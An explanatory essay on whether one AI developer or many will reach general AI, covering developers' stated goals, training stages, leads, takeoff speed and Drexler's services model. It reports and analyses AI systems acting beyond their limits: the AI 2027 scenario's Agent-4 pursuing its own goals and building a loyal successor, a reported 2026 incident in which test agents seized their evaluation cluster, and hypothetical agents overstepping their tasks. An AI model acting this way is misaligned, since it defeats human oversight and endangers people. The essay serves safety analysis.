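# General AI: one developer's race or many, and what that means for safety

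## What AI developers say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Several companies say their goal is to build one or the other. Progress towards these goals has been quick. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

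Some people who follow the field expect one developer (a company or state project that trains its own AI models; "lab" means the same) to reach general AI well ahead of everyone else, while others expect many developers to get there at about the same time with similar systems. They also disagree about whether commercial rivalry makes the attempt faster, more dangerous, or both. In much of this discussion, people assume that general AI would be just a very capable tool that carries out the task it is given and then stops. The companies' own descriptions of what they are building only partly fit that assumption.

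### Five developers and their goals

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the developers that build them. Five companies or company divisions come up constantly in discussions of the frontier: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until this year.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-known definition of AGI. Its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the Charter as news in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). Under this definition, the systems have to work largely on their own and do better than people, not just equal them, at most of the work that somebody would pay for. A system that passed every university exam but needed a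 person to direct each step would not qualify.

OpenAI's wording has varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and the economic measure. More recently, in *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept AGI in the mission without defining it, and gave the goal as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He wants to avoid a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence.

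Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, formed by merging DeepMind with another Google team, Google Brain. By Google DeepMind's account, DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems. One early result was DQN, which was general in the sense that one program learned to play 49 different Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. The laboratory also builds narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. It presents AGI as the point that AI will "ultimately" reach. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the laboratory's mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which would suit almost any AI company. Google Cloud, the group's computing services business, defines AGI more specifically as systems that can match human intelligence across a range of tasks.

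Matching people across "a range of tasks" is a lower standard than outperforming them at most valuable work. Google and OpenAI could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. An announcement that somebody has "reached AGI" means little without a definition.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to the modest picture. *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's aim as frontier systems that are "reliable, interpretable, and steerable". Interpretable means that people can find out why a system produced what it did, and steerable means that people can direct it. The company describes Claude as a practical tool for businesses and other organisations. These descriptions cover how the systems should behave, but not how capable they should be. Amodei is much less modest about capability. If scaling laws hold for only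 another year or two, he expects what he calls "Powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is hard to think of as a tool in the ordinary sense. (Scaling laws are observed patterns in how models' general abilities grow as developers use more computing power on them.)

Meta aims to go beyond AGI. In a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg promises to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning a system that knows its user well and helps with whatever the user values. He contrasts this with unnamed rivals who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. He adds that Meta will have to be careful about which systems it "open sources". In this industry, that usually means releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone with the hardware can run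 it.

SpaceXAI's goal is less clear. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said the plan was "to build a good AGI" with the overarching purpose of trying to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The mission in SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe* is more modest. It is to build AI tools that assist researchers with complex problems, and it does not mention superintelligence. But on 4 October 2026, Musk described SpaceX as a superintelligence company and said that the AI unit would become SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026).

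That rename is weak evidence of a technical goal, because the US government had just given the word a new meaning. In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The order's definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces, covers everything that US law already classed as artificial intelligence, so it would include a film recommender. Zuckerberg's letter predates the order by more than a year, and he plainly meant something stronger.

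### Tools or autonomous workers

A strictly instruction-following system carries out only the tasks people specify. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's Charter definition describes agents, as does a passage in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale. SpaceX writes that it is developing a platform called Macrohard, partly to create "a fully AI-operated software company". The passage deserves more weight than a slogan on a website because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus, but SpaceX may not achieve the goal it describes.

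A fair defence of the modest picture is that "autonomous" can describe how a system works without implying anything about who picks the goal. A building contractor works with a lot of autonomy but still builds the house the client ordered. Several companies describe the future in roughly these terms. Zuckerberg wants people to direct superintelligence towards what they value in their own lives, and OpenAI writes that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". DQN is a small example, since people specified the score and the program found the moves.

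The developers do not want a system that waits for a person at every step, which rules out one version of the modest picture. But they mostly say that people should set the goals, which is consistent with another version. Whether a system with that much freedom in how it pursues goals would keep to the ones it was given is an empirical question, and a mission statement can't settle it. Developers also use such statements to attract staff, customers and investors, which is a reason to read them as evidence of ambition rather than as specifications.

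### Four questions that people treat as one

The claim that "companies are racing to build a general AI that does what we tell it" contains at least four separate questions:

1. Will the system be general, or will developers end up with many specialised products?
2. Will it only execute what people specify?
3. Will one developer get there first, by a wide margin?
4. Does rivalry between developers make the arrival faster, or less safe?

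Suppose two developers finish, six weeks apart, systems that can do any desk job, and a client asks each system to raise a shop's profits. The first developer's system drafts a pricing plan and stops. The second developer's system drafts the plan, then opens credit accounts and rents servers that nobody mentioned. Both systems are general, but only the first keeps to the task it was given. Neither developer has a wide lead. If the second developer skipped a month of testing to catch up, rivalry made its system arrive sooner and made it less safe. How general a system is, whether it goes beyond its task, how wide a developer's lead is, and how rivalry affects speed and safety can each change without changing the other three.

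People offer the most reassurance about the second question, but a reassuring answer to it settles less than they tend to assume. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that professional soldiers might refuse. The drones do exactly what somebody specified, and the danger comes from who gives the orders, which bears on the third question.

On the fourth point, the developers' statements of principle differ. In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...". It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also says it must be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone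 would not give it enough influence. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The two companies could both be right, about different periods or kinds of risk.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

Developers talk about pausing "training" or holding back "a model", but these terms can mean quite different things. A frontier model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers make one in roughly three stages.

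In the first stage, pre-training, engineers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and often images and other data. At each point the model predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. This stage needs huge amounts of hardware. SpaceXAI has planned to equip its Memphis facility with a million GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

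A freshly pre-trained model continues text well but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic test, a person or another model scores each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Much of a model's skill at long, many-step tasks comes from this stage. So do many of its habits, good and bad, because the procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score. Grok 4.8, a SpaceXAI model with 2.5 trillion parameters, is a recent example of this order of training. According to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*, Musk said he expected it to finish its initial training that week and then begin reinforcement learning.

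Deployment is the stage at which people use the model. It often starts inside the company, where staff test the model and work with it, and then extends to selected customers and the public. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during use. Altman defends what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each level of capability as the company reaches it, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from what happens.

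The stages overlap across models. A developer may be pre-training one model, running reinforcement learning on a second and selling a third at the same time. It can also produce a new version by repeating the later stages on a model it has already pre-trained, which avoids repeating the most expensive step. A pause at one stage can therefore leave the others running. A developer that stops reinforcement learning can go on pre-training its next model, and one that cancels a public release may still use the finished model in-house, for instance to help design its successor. Amodei proposes giving governments the power to block the deployment of a model that outside testers find too dangerous. That power alone would not stop a developer from training more models, and it would restrict in-house use only if the law counted that as deployment.

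### Leads, takeoff and loss of control

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, measured in months or in capability. Musk used months when he said that SpaceX would have a model at the level of its rivals' best in "2 to 3 months", as Asianet Newsable reported. The same lead in months is a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose that two developers follow the same path, one of them $L$ months behind, and that the length of task their systems can complete doubles every $d$ months. The leader's systems can then handle tasks $2^{L/d}$ times as long. With a six-month lead, that is about 1.4 times if the doubling time is a year and four times if it is three months.

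Progress might speed up a great deal if AI systems took over designing and training better AI systems, which is called automated AI research. Some developers think this has begun or soon will. In 2025, Meta said it had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, though slowly. OpenAI expects automated AI research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it would last, and estimates range from weeks to many years. A developer's lead that would be trivial in a ten-year takeoff could be very large in a ten-week one.

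A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else, including governments. Releasing a better product first falls far short of that. The argument that an ordinary lead could become decisive rests mostly on automated AI research, in which the leader's systems would build better systems faster than rivals could keep up. Altman's scenario, in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, is different because those companies might hold each other in check.

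Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is one of four risks for which Amodei wants compulsory outside testing, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI without limits (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Even a developer in fifth place could lose control of its system, if the system were capable enough. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could be dangerous even without losing control, because it might use its systems to rule everyone else.

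## The case that one developer will pull far ahead

People who expect a single winner in general AI argue that AI may at some point improve so quickly that a developer with a lead of a few months could go from human-level systems to superintelligence before its nearest rival reaches human level. They largely accept that in most industries the second company is close behind the first, and that the gap has little effect outside the market.

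### Bostrom's comparison of lead and takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. Based on past technology races, he takes a lead of roughly a few months to a few years as normal. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

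He then considers takeoffs of different lengths, as does the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Leads are almost never that short, so the leader would very probably finish before anyone else had started. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, so a project two years behind would have time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks, and several projects would go through takeoff at the same time. A moderate takeoff takes months or years, about as long as the usual lead, so either outcome is possible.

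Bostrom thinks the leader's chances in a moderate takeoff are better than this comparison suggests, because progress would be uneven. He expects the steepest growth just after what he calls the crossover, the point at which most further improvement starts to come from the AI itself instead of the people working on it. Suppose it takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, and that the second project is six months behind. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the second project reaches the crossover, even though the takeoff lasted twice as long as the lead. Bostrom therefore writes that the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". It might then stop the other projects and set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

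Critics sometimes overlook the moderate takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, for example, treats a takeoff of days or even hours as Bostrom's major argument for a decisive advantage. Showing that AI won't improve that fast would weaken his case, but a moderate takeoff could still give one developer that advantage.

### How automated research would widen a lead

One developer could pull far ahead by automating AI research. It trains a model that can do part of its research staff's work, such as writing training code, running experiments and sorting through the results. The staff get more done each week, so the next model arrives sooner and can take over a larger share of the work, while a rival without such a model continues at the pace of its human researchers.

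*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a month-by-month story, uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. A multiplier of 3 means that a developer makes as much progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. If the leader works at 3 for six months while its rival works at 1, the leader gets through 18 months of ordinary research to the rival's six, and the gap between them grows by a year's worth of research. The multiplier covers only better algorithms. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to these and the rest to more computing power, so tripling algorithmic progress would only double progress overall.

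Whether the rival can ever catch up depends on the shape of the growth. Bostrom describes the rate at which a system improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, a formula that the reading notes *Timing and takeoff (75-80)* also record. Optimisation power $O$ is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance $R$ is how hard the system is to improve. With $I$ for the system's capability,

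$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Suppose that after the crossover the AI itself supplies the effort, so that $O = I$, and that a rival follows the same path $L$ months behind.

- If $R$ stays constant, growth is exponential. The rival always has the same fraction of the leader's capability.
- If each gain makes the next one easier, so that $R = k/I$, then $I = k/(T-t)$, where $T$ is a date at which the formula runs off to infinity. The leader's capability is $1 + L/(T-t)$ times the rival's. With a six-month lead, that is 1.25 times two years before $T$ and 7 times one month before it.
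- If each gain makes the next one harder in proportion, so that $R = kI$, capability grows in a straight line and the ratio falls towards 1.

For one developer to pull very far ahead, and not just stay ahead, growth must be faster than exponential for at least a while, although hardware and physical limits would keep it from continuing forever. The case probably depends mainly on whether such growth happens. If good research ideas become harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them, the leader slows down and the others catch up.

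### Yudkowsky on runaway improvement and the only attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more extreme version of this argument years before Bostrom's book. In late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected gradual change spread over many inventors, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or less, without much help from the rest of the economy.

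His central reason is that an AI could improve its own intelligence, and the improved version could do it again. People have accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, but the brains that make their discoveries are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. While each fission set off slightly less than one further fission on average, the reaction died away. When the average rose to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Similarly, a small change in how much further improvement each improvement brings could be the difference between a project that stalls and one that keeps accelerating. He also pointed to human evolution. Only humans have been to the Moon, although their brains have much the same design as chimpanzees' brains and are only three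 or four times the size.

Yudkowsky's view that the scarce ingredient was insight, which a small team might have, has held up badly. Frontier models have come from larger and larger training runs at companies that can afford them, and outsiders have been able to watch the progress for years. But the threshold argument doesn't depend on the size of the team. People have done nearly all AI research so far, so its history is a poor guide to what happens once they are no longer needed.

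In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers may get only one chance at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. They say people can survive and correct their mistakes only until an AI system is strong enough to overpower humanity. Developers have to do all their testing before that point, but their method has to work after it, in conditions that nobody could test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. A system that can take over could also stop anyone from building a second one. On this account, the developer in front gains nothing, because its AI gets the decisive advantage.

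The argument is weaker if capability rises slowly enough for developers to see near-misses first. One arguably happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Such a warning helps only if developers change their methods in response and the new methods still work on much stronger systems.

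### AI 2027's single leader

*AI 2027* is the most detailed account of how one company might get ahead. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and others published it on 3 April 2025. The leader in their scenario is OpenBrain, a fictional company they invented to avoid singling out a real one. They imagine the other companies 3–9 months behind. DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

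OpenBrain gets ahead by training its models to be good at AI research in particular. This is how its algorithmic progress speeds up in the scenario:

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | about 50 |

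In the scenario, comparing public models would understate OpenBrain's lead. Rivals sometimes catch up with the models it has released. In early 2026, several match Agent-0, the predecessor of Agent-1, one of them with an open-weight model. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has already been using in-house. It then keeps Agent-2 from the public, partly because of the danger and partly because it wants to concentrate on research. Only OpenBrain's leaders and a small team, a few dozen US officials and many Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

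In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, the leading American company, in February 2027. By October, the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's researchers have found evidence that Agent-4 is working towards its own goals. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they do, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other ending they slow down, and the US president makes the trailing American companies give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. This government intervention helps OpenBrain get far ahead, which gives it time to shut Agent-4 down and build something safer.

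AI 2027 treats its scenario as uncertain. When it was published, its most likely year for AGI was 2027, but its median estimates were later. It says that the story is much less well grounded after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

### How the authors have graded it

The AI Futures Project has compared its AI 2027 scenario with events several times. In February 2026, it estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them.

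The latest update, of 10 November 2026, is much more alarming. Drawing on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is already speeding up AI research by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of reaching that level by November was less than 4%.

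The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations place the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

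This is a large change to base mostly on one assessment of one company. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes reliably grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted.

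The grades also measure how fast AI is improving, not whether one company is pulling ahead of the rest. Five developers who all doubled their speed together would score just as well. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, does compare a few of the predictions about rivals with reality. It calls the predicted six-month gap with China basically right, although one index of capabilities puts it at about four months. As far as the authors can tell, China has not merged its AI projects into one. They also doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security they predicted for OpenBrain by mid-2026.

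### The lead as time for caution

If one developer pulls far ahead, safety depends mostly on what that developer does, and even excellent safety practices at trailing companies would have little effect on the outcome. A few executives and officials would decide whether a worrying test result is a reason to stop, as the committee does in *AI 2027*.

A leader that is six months ahead could pause development and spend up to six months on safety work before a rival catches up, provided the rival doesn't speed up in the meantime. In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent steals Agent-2 and closes to within two months of OpenBrain, which loses most of the time it could have spent on safety. People who hold this view therefore see protecting a model's parameters from theft as a safety measure as well as a commercial one.

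Two months might be enough if AI could do the safety research. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, two months would bring about eight years of ordinary progress. But OpenBrain would be relying on a system it suspects of working against it, and it would need a way to check the results.

Amodei applies the same limit to countries. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer, which matters because a lead doesn't help safety if its holder always wants a bigger one before slowing down.

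The view also affects what safety researchers should work on now. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that people should push towards a slow takeoff when they can, because it leaves more time for safety work. But they would direct today's safety research mainly at fast takeoffs, because much less work would get done in total, so each additional piece would probably make a bigger difference.

### Whether a leader can keep its secrets

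An obvious objection is that a lead built on ideas and software will shrink as rivals learn from the leader. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, describes several ways this happens. Rivals train their models on the leader's outputs (distillation), spies steal secrets, researchers read each other's blog posts, and ideas spread at San Francisco house parties. Followers also save computing power by using methods that the leader has already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that following American developers roughly halves the Chinese lag, from 13–14 months to 6–7.

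Kokotajlo answered a version of this objection well before *AI 2027*, in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The objection was that AI development would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and no single winner. He replied that if AI packs decades of change into a few years, a lead of a year or two equals a decade or more of progress at the older pace. Copying also takes time. In *AI 2027*, a thief who takes Agent-2 in February is behind again by March, when OpenBrain has Agent-3.

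Stolen parameters also need hardware to run on. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. A Chinese rival with a perfect copy of the leader's best system could therefore run far fewer copies of it, and would get much less research done. This is a good reply for China, but it does little to explain why one American company would stay ahead of another with similar data centres.

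A leader can also share less. Many leaks come through products and publications, and a developer that keeps its best model in-house prevents both kinds. It loses revenue by doing so, but investors have funded leading AI projects for years before the projects made money. Anthropic has already withheld some of what it knows about its own acceleration. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment by saying that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

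These replies work better against the gradual spread of ideas than against theft. Lifland and colleagues themselves think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the parameters too. After such a theft, the size of the lead would depend on how much computing power each side has and how quickly the leader improves on what was stolen.

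### From better software to dominance

Another objection is that a large lead may not give a developer a decisive strategic advantage. A company with excellent software still has no army, and a government can raid or disconnect the buildings where its systems run. Chips, drones and weapons need factories, which take time to build however good the designs are.

People who expect a decisive advantage reply that software can gain control of physical power that others have built. Christiano considers hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as areas where AI systems could have an advantage over people. In *AI 2027*, US defence officials already see Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once.

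Some people also cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred soldiers overthrew empires of millions. The Spanish had help from epidemics and from many local allies who hoped to gain from the empires' fall. It is debatable whether this weakens or strengthens the comparison, because an AI system or its owner would also look for allies and would find many in a divided world.

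A company's most likely ally is its own government. In the scenario, OpenBrain sells its services to the Department of Defense and tries hard to stay on good terms with the White House, which it sees as almost the only body that could stop it. If the government came to depend on OpenBrain, it could supply everything the company lacks. It could also take the company over, an option officials discuss. The argument that a lead in software brings dominance is therefore stronger for a state that has a leading developer within its borders than for the developer alone.

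Turning designs into working factories and weapons would still take months or years. A rival with nuclear weapons could use that time to threaten or attack the leader's data centres, which gives the leader a reason to hide how far ahead it is.

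## The case for many developers and many systems

People who expect a single leader think of general AI as one system that one developer builds first and then improves. Critics doubt different parts of this view. Some expect general ability to come from many systems that each do part of the work. Others think advances in AI are too small and too widely shared for any team to get far ahead of the rest. Others think a new system would change the world so slowly that being first would bring little power. A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others. For instance, one company could own all the specialised services, or ten companies could each sell a similar all-purpose system.

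### AI as a growing stock of services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest account of how general AI could exist without a general agent. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

He starts from the services that AI systems perform for people, such as translating a document or searching the internet. Developers keep adding services and improving the old ones until, together, they cover nearly everything people want done, at a superintelligent level. The services then have general intelligence collectively, and no single system needs to have it.

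The stock includes services that build other services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a rare kind of scan. One service turns the request into a specification, another prepares the training data, a third trains a model, a fourth tests it and a fifth monitors it in use. None of the five modifies itself. Drexler thinks AI could speed up AI research in this way until each improvement speeds up the next. He therefore accepts much of the argument about automated research, but he rejects the idea that such improvement requires an agent rewriting its own code. He also distinguishes learning from competence. A translation service can translate very well without learning anything while it works, because the learning happened earlier, in a different process that people can supervise separately.

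CAIS allows for agents, but Drexler treats them as one class of product rather than the "engine of progress". He expects that strongly self-modifying agents will become easier to build, but that there will be less reason to build them. By the time they appear, people would already have superintelligent services, which could do the same work and help contain a dangerous agent.

### One drug trial, run two ways

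Suppose a company wants to know whether a new drug prevents strokes. It could give the whole job to a single agent. The agent reads the earlier research, writes the trial's protocol, signs up hospitals, assigns patients to the drug or a placebo, watches for side effects and analyses the results. It can adjust any part of the plan in response to any other, so if recruitment is slow, it can loosen the entry criteria the same day. But the agent responsible for finishing on time also decides whether a patient's bleeding counts as a side effect, and its reasons may be somewhere in months of work that nobody has read.

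The company could instead buy separate services. One reviews earlier trials and estimates that 20% of such patients have a stroke within two years. The company's doctors decide that a fall to 15% would be worth having. A statistics service then works out how many patients each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.85]}{(0.20 - 0.15)^2} \approx 900$$

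A human statistician or a rival service can check that number in minutes. Another service drafts the protocol, and an ethics committee reads it. A service from a different supplier counts side effects without information about who received the drug or when the company hopes to finish. Each service delivers its output and stops, and none has the whole trial as its goal.

The handovers take time. Peter McCluskey, one of Drexler's reviewers, considered a similar split in the search for a cancer cure and thought that human checks might delay the cure by anything from hours to months. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would strongly tempt people to use a single agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling. In the stroke trial, ten handovers with two days of checking each would add 20 days to two years of following patients, or about 3%. Checks would slow software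 work far more. If writing and testing a piece of code takes ten minutes, a two-day check makes each round nearly 300 times as long, and AI research consists largely of such rounds. Drexler answers that people can guide and monitor basic research from outside its central loop, and save close checking for systems that act in the world. That would keep the research fast but leave the fastest-moving part of AI development with the least supervision.

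### Hanson on two kinds of lumpiness

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, saw Drexler as a partial ally. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he explains that he and Drexler both argue against "lumpiness", but in different things.

Hanson's own claim is about innovation. He thinks a sudden takeover by one small project is unlikely because innovation rarely comes in lumps big enough for one team to outrun the world. A simple model shows why the size of the lumps matters. Suppose that two equally good teams each make $n$ equal-sized advances a year on average, at random times. After a year, the typical gap between them (one standard deviation), as a fraction of average progress, is

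$$\sqrt{2/n}$$

With four big advances a year, the gap is about 71%, and luck alone can put one team far in front, but with 400 small advances the gap is about 7%. The model assumes advances are independent. If each advance makes the next come sooner, as people who expect a single leader believe, even a small gap can grow.

A task is lumpy if one broad system can do it far more efficiently than several narrower systems could. Drexler thinks that most tasks are not lumpy and can be split among narrow services, and that a service with a narrow enough task has little reason to take over the world to complete it.

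Either claim could be true without the other. If innovation comes in many small steps but tasks don't divide well among narrow systems, many developers will end up with similar systems, each broad enough to worry about. If innovation comes in a few large leaps but tasks do divide well, one developer might sell nearly all of the world's narrow services.

Hanson defends Drexler by comparing AI to firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant companies, and most scholars now think they were wrong. A firm does best to make things itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, buying from someone else tends to be cheaper, which keeps firms smaller. Hanson suspects that people who expect one huge, unstructured AI are repeating Marx and Engels's mistake. If large AI firms are dangerous,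 he would start by removing policies that favour size, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

The comparison is useful, but it doesn't settle how lumpy AI is. A developer pays for a training run once, however many people use the model, which favours large suppliers. A general model also coordinates its abilities internally, without contracts.

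### The arrival of foundation models

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but developers built foundation models, which they train once on very broad data and then use for many tasks. One such model can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and general models now beat many earlier specialised systems. Their success is the main objection to CAIS. Drexler had argued that putting so many abilities into one system would be more complicated than building separate services, but developers got them all from one training method.

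The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes, had predicted something close to this. He expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to work sooner and with less computing power. But in computer vision and language, end-to-end systems, in which one model learns every step from input to output, had overtaken structured ones. He expected a single general agent to overtake services at most tasks once somebody could build it. A second critic argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that competes with a unified agent. The critic also expected services that need similar abilities to merge for efficiency. Language models fit that prediction well, since summarising a contract and summarising a medical paper draw on many of the same skills.

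Four years after his report, when GPT-4 was available, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He wrote that the technology had moved far from anything he had anticipated, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument from complexity. He still thought the services model fitted what was happening. Developers adapt a general model to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which makes it cheaper, more reliable or better at those jobs. General ability therefore makes specialised services easier to produce. He also expected the best general products to combine several models, with one interpreting what the user wants and coordinating the others.

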